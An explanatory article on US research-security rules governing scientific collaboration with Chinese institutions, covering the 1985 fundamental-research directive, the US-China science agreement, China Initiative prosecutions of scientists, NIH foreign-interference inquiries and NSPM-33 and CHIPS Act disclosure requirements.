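# US research-security rules on scientific collaboration with Chinese institutions

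## What research security means and why China is its main concern

Research security refers to measures meant to stop foreign governments from misusing, covertly influencing or taking a country's research. In the United States, they apply mostly to federally funded science at universities and laboratories, and since 2018 officials have aimed most of them at China. They range from criminal cases against professors to bans on spending federal money on work with named Chinese institutions.

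*Federal Research Security Policies*, a report by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service (2025), notes that Congress has never defined research security in statute. The definition in use comes from White House guidance on National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which President Trump issued in the last week of his first term, in January 2021. It defines research security as protecting research from misappropriation that harms national or economic security, related violations of research integrity, and interference by foreign governments.

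Research integrity, meaning honesty in proposing, doing and reporting research, is an older idea than research security and applies with or without a foreign partner. When the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, discovered a series of policy violations with foreign links in 2018, it set up a working group on "foreign influences on research integrity". Because research security grew out of this older idea, a scientist can break a research-security rule by leaving a Chinese appointment off a grant form, even without passing on any secret.

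US research law names four foreign countries of concern: China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. China is also America's largest scientific partner. NSPM-33 names China among governments that have not shown "a reciprocal dedication to open scientific exchange".

### Fundamental research and the 1985 directive

The rule that still governs open science in the United States dates from the Cold War. In the early 1980s officials feared that the Soviet Union was arming itself with American technology. They used export regulations and an amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended, according to Physics Today. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, concluded that a good deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but little of it through universities and open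 scientific communication.

President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production. The products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded research, the agency has to use classification, and it must decide whether to classify the work before awarding the grant. The directive has no category for research that is unclassified but too sensitive to share with foreigners.

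The policy has two weak points. Its ban on other restrictions makes an exception for "applicable U.S. Statutes", so Congress can restrict unclassified research by passing a law. Agencies must also periodically review active grants for possible classification, which Physics Today described as a loophole because a project that starts open can later be classified. Even so, the policy has lasted. The Defense Department restated it in 2008 and again in a later memorandum by Under Secretary Ashton Carter, who wrote that classification is "the only appropriate mechanism", as quoted by the First Amendment Coalition.

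Export law contains a matching exemption. Normally, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" and may need a licence. But the Commerce Department does not control technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish, provided they have accepted no secrecy terms for proprietary or national-security reasons. An American professor can therefore explain such work to a Chinese doctoral student without a licence. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) still treats NSDD-189 as current policy, though it describes signs that Washington is narrowing the protection.

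NSDD-189 protects information, but it has no rule about who may join a project or who else may pay the scientist. Most research-security measures deal with those matters. When an agency asks a physicist about a second post in Wuhan, for example, a Chinese partner may lose a collaborator, but the agency has not restricted publication. The Congressional Research Service therefore regards the newer rules as generally consistent with the directive, and expects any loss of foreign access to results to be a side effect.

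### From the 1979 agreement to the peak of joint work

The United States began scientific exchange with China as a way to build closer ties with Beijing as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. On 31 January 1979, weeks after the two countries established diplomatic relations, President Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed a science and technology agreement, the first major agreement between their governments. It provided for exchanges of scholars and students, joint projects and conferences. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) counts some 30 agency-level protocols and 40 sub-agreements made under it, in fields from agriculture to nuclear safety. The agreement is not a treaty, so it did not need a Senate vote.

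Joint publication followed, slowly at first and then rapidly. According to *Publications Output*, from the federal National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, 7.0% of American papers with a foreign co-author had a Chinese co-author in 2004. China overtook the United Kingdom as the leading partner between 2008 and 2010, and its share reached 26.3% in 2020 before falling to 24.2% in 2022.

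The date when US-China scientific collaboration peaked depends on the measure. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* (2025), published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, puts the peak in 2019 for joint papers on 74 critical technologies. The share of China's papers with an American co-author peaked earlier, in 2017, according to *Scientific American*, partly because China's total output was growing so quickly that joint papers could increase while their share fell. *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* (Simon and Wagner, 2025) also puts the peak in 2017, at about 55,000 joint papers. That is hard to reconcile with the NCSES data, which imply a higher figure of about 58,500 in 2022. Around 2019 is a reasonable estimate given all these sources.

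In June 2023 members of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party recommended letting the agreement expire. The two governments extended it six months at a time until it lapsed in August 2024. On 13 December 2024 they signed a five-year renewal on narrower terms.

The renewed U.S.-China science and technology agreement covers only cooperation between government bodies. Earlier versions had explicitly encouraged work among universities and students, and across the social sciences and humanities, but American negotiators had all of that removed, according to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*. The State Department said that the agreement "does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). Associated Press' *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats*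 lists artificial intelligence and quantum computing among the excluded technologies. In return, the United States obtained provisions on sharing data and on the safety of visiting scientists, including a clause against arbitrary detention and exit bans.

None of this forbids a university to work with a Chinese one. American officials had always held that the agreement governed only the government's own activities, so universities lost only official encouragement. The new text still drew criticism from both sides. *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024) reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the Select Committee, accused the outgoing Biden administration of limiting its successor's options. Mark Cohen, a specialist in Chinese intellectual property law, called the agreement "a narrow and weak bridge" in China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science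 and Technology Agreement* (2025), though he preferred it to having no framework.

### The case for restriction

The security argument starts from how China organises its science. Military-civil fusion is the Chinese leadership's policy of joining civilian research and industry to the armed forces, so that each can use the other's technology, people and facilities. The US Defense Department regards China's civilian research system as an integral part of this effort. If that is right, an American chemist can learn little about the risk by vetting a Chinese co-author, because even an honest civilian does not decide how the work is later used.

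Chinese law adds to the concern. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. Cohen also points to a 1986 regulation that requires Chinese scholars abroad to disclose potential patents to the Chinese embassy in certain circumstances. These texts establish what the state may demand, but not how often it does so. Security officials have to plan for what the state could demand as well as what it usually does.

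Some of the conduct at issue is hard to defend as open science. China's talent programmes, of which the Thousand Talents Plan is the best known, recruit scientists working abroad, sometimes for a second post alongside the first. Some schemes require the scientist to hide the arrangement, and Congress has since made that one mark of a "malign" programme. If the contract is hidden, the American funder cannot tell that it is paying for time or results that someone else has also bought. In August 2018 Francis Collins, then director of NIH, warned universities that foreign entities had mounted systematic programmes to influence NIH researchers and peer reviewers. Peer review is an especially tempting target because grant applications contain ideas that the applicants have not yet published. Some ties, however, went undisclosed because most federal agencies, as late as the 2018 fiscal year, did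 not require applicants to disclose nonfinancial conflicts of interest.

Critics also complain that the exchange was one-sided. In 2017 US patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents from projects under the science agreement that Chinese parties had commercialised with no commercial benefit to the United States. According to Cohen, until March 2019 Chinese import regulations gave the Chinese side ownership of improvements to technology developed in China, despite the agreement's provisions on equitable sharing. China reportedly withheld influenza strains that American vaccine makers needed, and in 2019 it cut off access to US-funded coronavirus work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The patent count is stronger evidence of a bad bargain than of theft. The withheld strains and lost laboratory access are harder to explain away, because the exchange was supposed to give the United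 States access.

### The case for exchange

The oldest argument against restricting collaboration is that research about to be published can't be stolen. Fundamental research appears in journals that anyone in China can read, so barring a Chinese co-author delays access very little and deprives the American team of a colleague. NSDD-189 rests on this reasoning, which still has serious support. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reviewed the matter in 2024 and judged the directive's principles valid, while acknowledging that civilian innovation now matters far more to military power than it did in 1985, when the directive was issued.

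The argument for openness is sound for finished results. It is much weaker for unpublished data, applications under review, and the practical skill people pick up by working together in a laboratory. Defenders of openness can concede this and still object that a rule against co-authorship is a poor way to protect a confidential grant application.

A newer reply is that the United States may now learn more than China from their scientific agreement, although China was the main learner in 1979. NCSES estimates in its 2026 indicators that China passed the United States in 2024 as the world's largest performer of research and development, at $1.028 trillion after adjustment for international comparison. China also publishes the most papers, although American researchers keep a high share of the most cited ones. AAU, the association of leading American research universities, noted that inventors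 in China received the most international patents in AI, quantum information science, biotechnology, semiconductors and nuclear technologies.

Simon and Wagner, writing for the Quincy Institute, a think tank sceptical of confrontation with China, add that Chinese science kept rising while joint work with Americans declined. They conclude that much Chinese science is home-grown and that accounts of what China gains from the exchange are probably exaggerated. By their own account, China relied more on foreign partners in earlier years, and very large numbers of its scientists trained in American laboratories over four decades. In 2023 there were still about 124,000 Chinese graduate students in the United States, compared with a reported 469 American students in China.

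They also argue that collaboration helps Americans see what Chinese scientists are doing. A scientist with colleagues in Shanghai hears what has worked and what has failed there long before it is published, and Chinese researchers increasingly publish in Chinese-language journals that few Americans read. Collaboration has also produced results that neither side could easily have achieved alone. CSIS cites a decades-long joint study that helped prevent millions of birth defects, and cooperation on influenza surveillance that improved the seasonal vaccine.

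The two camps disagree less than their language suggests. Simon and Wagner would themselves prohibit joint work on hypersonic weapons, advanced cryptography and leading-edge chip design. Within AI, they would leave research on ethics open, put safeguards around general optimisation algorithms and forbid work on targeting. Few people in this debate want to allow all collaboration or ban all of it. They disagree about how much of the research between those extremes is dangerous, and about who should decide what to restrict.

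### Four instruments and whom they bind

The US government draws it with four kinds of instrument, which differ a good deal in their reach.

| Instrument | How it works | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | The Justice Department brings criminal charges, as it did under the China Initiative of 2018–2022 | Anyone subject to US criminal law |
| Disclosure | Funding agencies require researchers to report outside support and foreign appointments, and to certify that they belong to no malign talent programme | "Covered individuals", the researchers who contribute significantly to a federally funded project; universities with more than $50 million a year in federal science funding must also run research-security programmes |
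| Lists | Departments name foreign organisations and people with whom dealings are limited | It depends on the list: the Commerce Department's Entity List binds exporters of controlled goods, software and technology, the Treasury's SDN list binds all Americans, and the Defense Department's Section 1286 list affects those who seek its research money |
| Funding bans | Congress or an agency forbids the use of federal money for certain work with China, as the Wolf Amendment has done for NASA since 2011 | The agency and those who spend its money |

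Privately funded projects are exempt from the disclosure duties and the funding bans, but they are still subject to export controls, sanctions and criminal law. None of these rules makes it an offence in itself to write a paper with a colleague in China.

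## The China Initiative: criminal cases against researchers, 2018–2022

On 1 November 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme to find and prosecute the theft of American technology for China's benefit. He said it would reach into "research labs and universities", according to AAJA Voices, a student newsroom of the Asian American Journalists Association. Over the next three years prosecutors charged about two dozen academic scientists, mostly with omitting information from forms.

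Sessions set ten goals for the initiative, which the Department of Justice (2021) listed on a public web page. Most concerned companies, foreign investment, supply chains and unregistered agents of the Chinese state. Two concerned universities, directing prosecutors to develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors" (researchers whom China might draw into transferring technology) and to educate colleges about foreign influence on campus. The department's National Security Division led the work. Its steering committee included a senior FBI official and the chief federal prosecutors of five districts, among them Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT. Sessions changed which cases officials looked for but relied on existing criminal law.

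### How agents found cases

In a 2020 statement reproduced by the USC US-China Institute, FBI Director Christopher Wray said the bureau was opening a China-related counterintelligence case nearly every ten hours. That is almost 900 a year. The figure includes hacking, export offences and ordinary espionage as well as cases involving universities, and only a small fraction of these investigations can have ended in an indictment.

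Leads on academics came from several sources. NIH wrote to universities about scientists whose published papers mentioned positions in China that their grant files omitted, and it passed some names to investigators. Border officers questioned scientists returning from China and took their laptops and phones. Informants also came forward, some of them with grudges, and agents sometimes found leads by searching the web. The National Security Division gave federal prosecutors intelligence and briefing materials for meetings in their districts, so many university administrators first heard of the threat from the office that might later charge their staff.

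### Why the charges were about paperwork

Economic espionage is hard to prove against a university scientist. Prosecutors must show that the defendant stole a trade secret and intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it substantially controls, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bill would toughen penalties for trade secret theft* (2026). A trade secret is information that its owner takes steps to keep secret. Most academic research is meant for publication, so a university laboratory often has no trade secrets.

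Undisclosed ties were much easier to charge. A grant application or tax return is a signed record that an agent can compare with a Chinese employment contract or bank statement. Prosecutors therefore relied on three groups of offences, none of which requires proof that anyone passed on a secret: false statements to a federal agency, which carry up to five years in prison; wire fraud, which carries up to twenty; and failures to report foreign income or bank accounts.

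A false-statement charge requires that the scientist knew the statement was false and that it was "material", meaning capable of influencing the agency's decision. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property by deceit, which is hard to show when the agency paid for research and received it. The outcome of most contested cases depended on one of these points.

This approach worked when the government could clearly trace the money. Song Guo Zheng, a rheumatologist at Ohio State University, pleaded guilty in November 2020 to making false statements. He received 37 months in prison and had to repay NIH more than $3.4 million. Xiao-Jiang Li, formerly of Emory University, pleaded guilty to filing a false tax return that omitted his income from Chinese universities. The Van Andel Research Institute in Michigan paid $5.5 million to settle a civil claim that it had failed to tell NIH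 about Chinese grants to two of its researchers.

### Anming Hu

Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, also held a part-time post at Beijing University of Technology. The lead FBI agent testified that the inquiry began with a web search that turned up a Chinese-language page linking Hu to a talent programme. Agents watched Hu and his son for nearly two years and found no spying. In February 2020 prosecutors charged him with three counts of wire fraud and three of making false statements.

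The prosecutors' case against Hu depended on the Wolf Amendment, which keeps NASA from funding bilateral work with China. They argued that Hu, by concealing his Beijing post, had caused his university to wrongly assure NASA that his projects complied. But Hu had sometimes mentioned his Beijing work to the university, and it was far from clear that the restriction covered a professor's personal affiliations at all. The jury deadlocked in June 2021. The government wanted a second trial, but in September Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu on every count. He found no evidence that Hu had meant to cheat NASA, which had received the research it paid for. The university later gave Hu his job back.

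### Gang Chen

Agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer and former department head at MIT, on 14 January 2021. A grand jury indicted him for wire fraud, failing to report a foreign bank account and making a false statement on a tax return. Prosecutors mainly alleged that he had hidden contracts, appointments and awards in China from the Department of Energy when he applied for a grant in 2017. They also pointed to about $19 million from a university in Shenzhen. MIT's president replied that this money supported a collaboration with MIT and did not belong to Chen.

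Chen's colleagues objected at once, and within a week close to 200 people had signed a letter in his defence. MIT told its faculty that it would pay his legal costs, according to The Wire China. The case failed over whether the missing information was material. The Energy Department's form did not require such disclosures until 2020, as WORLD's *Aiming at China, hitting scientists* reports, and department officials told prosecutors that the information would not have changed their decision to fund him. Prosecutors dropped all charges in January 2022. By then the laboratory had closed and Chen's research group had dispersed, according to *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022).

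It is difficult to see why nobody settled the question of the form before Chen's arrest, since prosecutors needed only to ask the agency they said he had deceived.

### Franklin Tao

Feng "Franklin" Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, was the first professor charged under the initiative, in August 2019. The FBI got its information from a visiting scholar who had quarrelled with him over authorship and, according to court filings, had demanded $300,000 from him. Prosecutors alleged that Tao had taken a talent-programme post at Fuzhou University and hidden it from Kansas, and thereby from the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funded his work.

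The evidence against Tao was stronger than the evidence against Hu or Chen. The jury heard that he had told the University of Kansas he was in Germany when he was in China. In April 2022 it convicted him on three counts of wire fraud and one of making a false statement, and acquitted him on four others. Judge Julie Robinson threw out the fraud convictions that September because Tao had done the research and the agencies had lost no money or property. In January 2023 she sentenced him to time served on the remaining count.

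The Tenth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed Tao's last remaining conviction in July 2024 by a 2–1 vote. The false statement was on a conflict-of-interest form he had filed with his university. The majority held that prosecutors had not shown how it could have influenced any funding decision by the Energy Department or NSF. Under this reasoning, a professor who deceives his employer could be dismissed for it without having committed a federal crime.

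### Charles Lieber

Charles Lieber, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, had received $15 million in grants from NIH and the Pentagon, according to the Washington Examiner's *China on campus*. He had also signed a Thousand Talents contract with Wuhan University of Technology that offered up to $50,000 a month, living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory. When Defense Department investigators asked him about the programme in 2018, he said that he had never been asked to take part. He then caused Harvard to make a similar statement to NIH.

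Agents arrested the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber on 28 January 2020. He then admitted on video that he had brought home cash from Wuhan, and prosecutors added tax and bank-reporting charges. In December 2021 a jury convicted him on all six counts. In April 2023 a judge sentenced him to the two days he had already served, six months of home confinement, a $50,000 fine and $33,600 in restitution. Two years later he joined a Tsinghua University graduate school in Shenzhen.

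The government won its case against Lieber because it could prove what he knew. He had a signed contract and unreported money, and he gave a false answer to a direct question. The government did not accuse him of giving away secrets, but the Justice Department announced his arrest together with the cases of two Chinese nationals. One was accused of concealing her rank in the Chinese army and the other of smuggling vials of biological material. The department's web page described all three as charged "in connection with aiding" China.

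### How many cases there were

The Department of Justice never published an official count of China Initiative cases or defined what made a case part of the initiative. *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report*, by APA Justice, an advocacy group for Asian American scientists, found 71 prosecutions on the department's page in June 2021 and identified 24 scientists in 23 cases. In written answers, the department's press office described the page's contents as cases "with a nexus to the PRC" (People's Republic of China). The test was loose enough that by November 2021 the page listed former CIA officers, army hackers, the chief financial officer of Huawei and even a recommendation to regulators about an undersea cable.

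The best independent dataset comes from MIT Technology Review, whose reporters started with the Justice Department's press releases and checked them against court records. The two sometimes did not match, the reporters explained in The China Project's *Inside the DOJ's China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review*. By December 2021 they had counted at least 150 defendants in 77 cases. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had been convicted. About a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and somewhat more concerned research integrity.

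The two counts differ partly because the department kept changing its own. Shortly after the reporters asked for comment, officials removed 39 defendants from the page, including some whose cases had failed. The version of 19 November 2021 still lists Chen's indictment but not the case against Hu, whom the judge had acquitted two months earlier. A success rate calculated from that page will therefore be too high.

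The conviction rate of about a quarter is a poor measure of how often prosecutors won the cases that reached a verdict. Some defendants were Chinese officers and hackers living in China, whom no American court was likely to try, and other cases were still pending.

Xie and his co-authors write that the initiative openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged two dozen. The commonly cited figure of 150 may be a mistake, because one of their sources, MIT Technology Review, counted about 150 defendants of all kinds, including companies, rather than scientists under investigation. The figure of two dozen charged is more reliable because it matches APA Justice's list of names.

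### The charge of ethnic profiling

Civil-rights groups argued that the government was treating Chinese ancestry as grounds for suspicion. The Asian American Scholar Forum (2024), which scientists founded in response to Chen's arrest, says that almost 90% of the defendants in the department's press releases up to June 2021 were of Asian descent. It adds that many faced no charge related to espionage and that the government does not normally treat some of the conduct at issue as criminal.

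The complaint predated the initiative. Gorski and Toomey (2021), lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union, recall the case of Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the National Weather Service. Prosecutors looked for espionage, did not find it and charged her with lesser offences, which they dropped five months later. The government eventually paid her about $1.8 million. Prosecutors also dropped charges in 2015 against Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University whom they had accused of sharing a restricted device with China.

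A 2021 study by the lawyer Andrew Kim for the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, looked more broadly at prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act. Kim found that Asian American defendants received sentences about twice as severe as those of other defendants, and that as many as one in three may have been falsely accused, by which he meant that they were never convicted of espionage or another serious crime.

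A 90% share does not by itself prove profiling. China's talent programmes recruit heavily among scientists of Chinese origin, and the defendants in the total include Chinese intelligence officers. A proper test would compare scientists of different backgrounds who had similar undisclosed ties to China, but no dataset allows this. The complaint is still partly valid, because officials looked for links with one country. They were bound to find unreported Chinese appointments more often than unreported German ones, and the people with Chinese appointments were mostly of Chinese descent. A programme can have this effect even if every prosecutor in it is fair. Lieber was charged although he is not of Chinese descent, so ancestry was not necessary for a charge, but it may still have made one more likely.

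The Department of Justice reported that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60% of its trade-secret cases had some link to China. The same percentages appear in the July 2020 version of its page (Department of Justice, 2020), so they were not new evidence of what the initiative had achieved. The initiative did have real successes, including the conviction of Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, whom a jury found guilty in November 2021 of attempting to steal trade secrets. He was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial. Cases like his are a good reason for vigorous counterintelligence but a weak one for charging professors over grant forms.

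### The February 2022 review

By early 2022, prosecutors in two cases had asked judges to bar any mention of the initiative because they expected defence lawyers to use it to win sympathy, according to ASEE Prism (2022), the magazine of the American Society for Engineering Education.

Matthew Olsen, head of the National Security Division, began a review soon after taking office in November 2021 and announced the result on 23 February 2022. Olsen (2022) said in *Countering Nation-State Threats* that the initiative "is not the right approach", and he replaced it with a strategy covering China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. He said that grouping cases under the China label had helped create "a harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to conduct linked to China, or viewed people with ties to China differently.

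In his speech, Olsen called the review "forward-looking" and said its key question was whether the framework still served the department's needs. He said he believed "genuine national security concerns" had driven the department's actions. He did not report any examination of past charging decisions for bias, and he did not admit that there had been any bias. The review is sometimes described as having cleared the department of bias, which goes further than Olsen's speech did.

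Under Olsen's changes, the National Security Division would actively supervise research cases. Before charging anyone, its lawyers would assess the evidence of intent and materiality and the connection to national or economic security, and consider whether a civil or administrative remedy would be enough. Scientists who voluntarily corrected earlier omissions and resolved the matter with their funder would be less likely to face prosecution. The cases against Hu and Chen had failed on intent and materiality. Olsen was asking prosecutors to consider, before an arrest, little more than the law already required them to prove at trial.

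### What continued afterwards

The department continued to prosecute its existing cases. It took Tao to trial less than four weeks after the speech. In May 2022 a jury convicted Mingqing Xiao, a mathematician at Southern Illinois University, of tax and bank-reporting offences, although the grant-fraud charges against him had failed. The law firm Dechert reviewed the following year's prosecutions in *A Year Later, Reports of the China Initiative's "Death" May Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*. It concluded that the department was still pursuing espionage and trade-secret theft, and had dropped the name and some of the more technical cases.

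Scrutiny of researchers has risen again since President Trump returned to office in 2025. Several of the new cases concern biological samples. Yunqing Jian, a researcher at the University of Michigan, pleaded guilty in November 2025 to smuggling a crop fungus and lying about it. The judge sentenced her to time served, and the government deported her.

Seth (2026), in *'China Initiative 2.0'*, reports that Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, described "an era of China Initiative 2.0" at a panel in June 2026. Fisher said there had been a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China, including home searches and border stops, though most had not yet led to charges. He sees many such clients because he defended Gang Chen, but his caseload does not show how many investigations there are nationally. Samson (2026), in *Trump's crackdown on Chinese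 researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*, notes that the present effort has no formal name. This makes it harder to measure than the original, which had a web page. Investigations can also do damage without an indictment. Seth reports that Danhao Wang, a Chinese semiconductor researcher at the University of Michigan, died in March 2026 shortly after federal officers had questioned him.

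### Attempts in Congress to revive the programme

House Republicans have tried to bring the initiative back both by ordinary legislation and through spending bills. None of these attempts has become law.

H.R. 1398, the first bill to pass a chamber, would have created a "CCP Initiative", named after the Chinese Communist Party. The House passed it by 237 votes to 180 in September 2024, according to the House Democratic Whip's *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act of 2024* (2024). The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee but took no further action, and the bill expired with that Congress in January 2025.

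The next attempt to revive the initiative was through the Justice Department's 2026 budget. The House Appropriations Committee's summary of the bill lists "the re-establishment of the DOJ China Initiative" among its aims. The instruction was in the committee's report, which is not law but which agencies usually follow. The committee approved the package 34 to 28 in September 2025. Civil-rights groups and more than 1,000 researchers and advocates campaigned against the language, and negotiators removed it before the House voted on the final act in January 2026 (Samson, *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*, 2026; Asian American Scholar Forum, *Community Victory*, 2026).

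H.R. 1468, a new version of the 2024 bill, is still pending. Representative Lance Gooden of Texas introduced it in February 2025. The House Judiciary Committee approved it 14–9 on 26 March 2026 and reported it on 15 June, when it went onto the House calendar. The wtfvote.us page *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* lists no later action.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2026) would set up a CCP Initiative in the National Security Division for six years, with its own resources and an annual report to Congress. The bill repeats the 2018 goal on "nontraditional collectors" almost word for word and again names researchers in laboratories and universities. Unlike Sessions's list, it defines a nontraditional collector as someone who is not a professional spy but collects sensitive technology or information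 for a foreign government's benefit. A professor who forgets to list an honorary post would not obviously meet that definition, but the bill does not tell prosecutors to apply Olsen's tests of intent and materiality before bringing a case. It creates no new offence, and the Attorney General could do nearly everything in it without legislation.

In July 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, introduced H.R. 9789, which would change espionage law to treat any company based in a foreign adversary country as an instrument of that country's government. According to Ripon Advance, the bill is meant to make it easier to prosecute people who steal trade secrets for such companies. Prosecutors would no longer have to argue over who controls a Chinese firm, but they would still have to prove that the defendant stole a trade secret.

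## Disclosure duties and talent-programme bans: NSPM-33 and the CHIPS and Science Act

The China Initiative led to charges against about two dozen academic scientists. By June 2026, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had written to employers about 273 scientists, of whom 179 had lost their place on NIH grants and three had criminal convictions. Congress and the White House have since extended such checks across the government. Most scientists who lead federally funded projects must now report their outside support, certify that they belong to no "malign" foreign talent programme and take a course in research security.

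### The NIH inquiries by letter

NIH awards grants to universities and medical centres rather than to individual scientists, so those institutions are primarily responsible for following the grant rules (Congressional Research Service, 2019). An inquiry therefore started with a letter to the scientist's employer, often after an NIH official noticed that a published paper mentioned a Chinese grant or post missing from the scientist's file. The employer investigated and replied, and it could dismiss the scientist, keep him off NIH grants or repay money. Hou reported in *More Scientists Dismissed for Undisclosed Foreign Ties, Says NIH* that more than 60 institutions had received letters at an early stage.

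*Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026) counts allegations against 721 scientists between 2017 and 12 June 2026. NIH contacted employers in 273 of these cases, 158 of them in 2018 and 2019. NIH staff had spotted the problem in about half of the 273, while 85 cases began with a self-disclosure and 53 with the FBI. China was the country of concern in 243.

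In 236 cases, or 86%, NIH found what it calls a serious violation, meaning an undisclosed grant, talent award, patent, company stake or other financial interest. It found no violation in ten. 122 scientists resigned or lost their jobs, and employers kept another 57 but excluded them from NIH grants. NIH also stopped using 214 of the scientists as peer reviewers. The government recovered money, or reached agreement to recover it, in 55 cases worth $39.6 million, 49 of them without the Justice Department.

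The high rate of violations suggests that NIH seldom wrote without reason. But NIH chose which of the 721 allegations to pursue and decided which omissions were serious. The figures count missing disclosures and do not show how many of these scientists had passed confidential material to China.

Accused scientists were in a weak position to defend themselves. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Research Security* (2026) that institutions usually answer the allegations because they hold the grants. NIH officials said that scientists could appeal to the agency directly but that none had. Interviewees said that a university may put its relationship with a funder ahead of its employee's defence, and one added that scientists often get too little information to dispute the accusation. Anming Hu was acquitted because prosecutors had to prove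 intent in open court, but a scientist whose university dismisses him after a letter from NIH has no comparable hearing.

New cases have become rarer since 2019, and fewer now come from the FBI. NIH has also cleared much of its backlog. Report on Research Compliance's *NIH Disavows China Initiative, Offers 'Trusted Asians' Support But Cases, Questions Linger* (2024) counted 61 open reviews in May 2024, and 26 remained in June 2026. But in October 2026, GAO called on NIH to manage the risk of foreign interference better.

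The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic science outside medicine, initially found far fewer violations. Its research-security chief, Rebecca Keiser, said there had been 16 to 20 since 2018, all but two related to China, according to the South China Morning Post's *Vast majority of US research institute disclosure violations related to China*.

### NSPM-33 and the common forms

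When the NIH inquiries began, each agency had its own disclosure rules. Congress changed this before the White House did. Section 223 of the defence policy act for 2021, which became law on 1 January 2021, required every large research agency to make applicants disclose all their research support.

President Trump issued NSPM-33 two weeks later. He directed agencies to standardise disclosure, share information about violations, keep their own staff out of foreign talent programmes and make large research institutions set up security programmes. He also told them to consider "conflicts of commitment", in which a scientist has incompatible obligations to more than one employer, as well as financial conflicts of interest. A professor who owes each of two universities nine months of work a year has a conflict of commitment, and so does one who has promised a foreign employer to withhold information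 from an American funder.

The Biden administration kept the memorandum. In January 2022 the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates the science agencies, issued guidance on carrying it out. The council defined the main terms, told agencies to harmonise their disclosure rules and outlined what a university security programme should contain. It placed the disclosure duties on principal investigators, who lead projects, and on other "senior/key persons". Graduate students are typically exempt.

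NSF published two common forms on the agencies' behalf in November 2023, and in February 2024 the White House told all agencies that spend more than $100 million a year on outside research to use them. NIH postponed its start date in March 2025. By February 2026, five years after NSPM-33 was issued, the forms were in use at NSF, NIH, NASA and the departments of Defense, Energy and Agriculture, according to AAU's *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026).

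### One applicant's paperwork

Suppose a materials scientist at an American university applies for an NSF grant. She holds an honorary post at a Chinese university, which also pays a doctoral student to work in her laboratory.

She lists her appointments, including the Chinese one, on the first common form, the Biographical Sketch. On the second, Current and Pending (Other) Support, she gives the amount, type and source of all research support she has or expects. The disclosure law, now in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, covers domestic and foreign support, whether it comes to her directly or through her university. It also covers in-kind help that takes up her time and directly supports her research, such as laboratory space, equipment, staff or students, so she has to report the doctoral student.

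A researcher must also disclose any contract with a foreign talent programme, even a harmless one. But the Congressional Research Service notes that foreign support with no bearing on her research may not need to go on the form.

The scientist certifies that her disclosure is current, accurate and complete, and agrees to update it when NSF asks. She and her university then make further certifications under NSF's *Important Notice No. 149* (2025), which brings together several requirements of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. NSF issued the notice in July 2025 and planned to apply it from 10 October, but a government shutdown delayed the start until 2 December. NSF explains which certification belongs where:

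| Where | Who certifies | What they certify |
|---|---|---|
| Biographical Sketch, and Current and Pending (Other) Support | Each senior/key person | That they took research-security training in the past 12 months and are not party to a malign foreign talent programme |
| Proposal cover sheet | The university's authorised representative | That all senior/key personnel have trained and have made their talent-programme certification, and that the university has no contract with a Confucius Institute |
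| NSF's Research.gov website, yearly | Principal investigators and co-investigators | Whether they take part in a malign programme |
| Research.gov, yearly | The university | Its financial support from sources linked to countries of concern |

NSF intends to extend the yearly talent-programme certification to all senior/key personnel.

### Who checks, and what an omission costs

Agencies differ in how closely they check proposals and projects. GAO reports that NSF and the Defense Department compare proposals with public and commercial data, and that the Energy Department reviews projects before and after funding them. NASA and NIH look into a proposal when someone reports a concern or they suspect a problem themselves.

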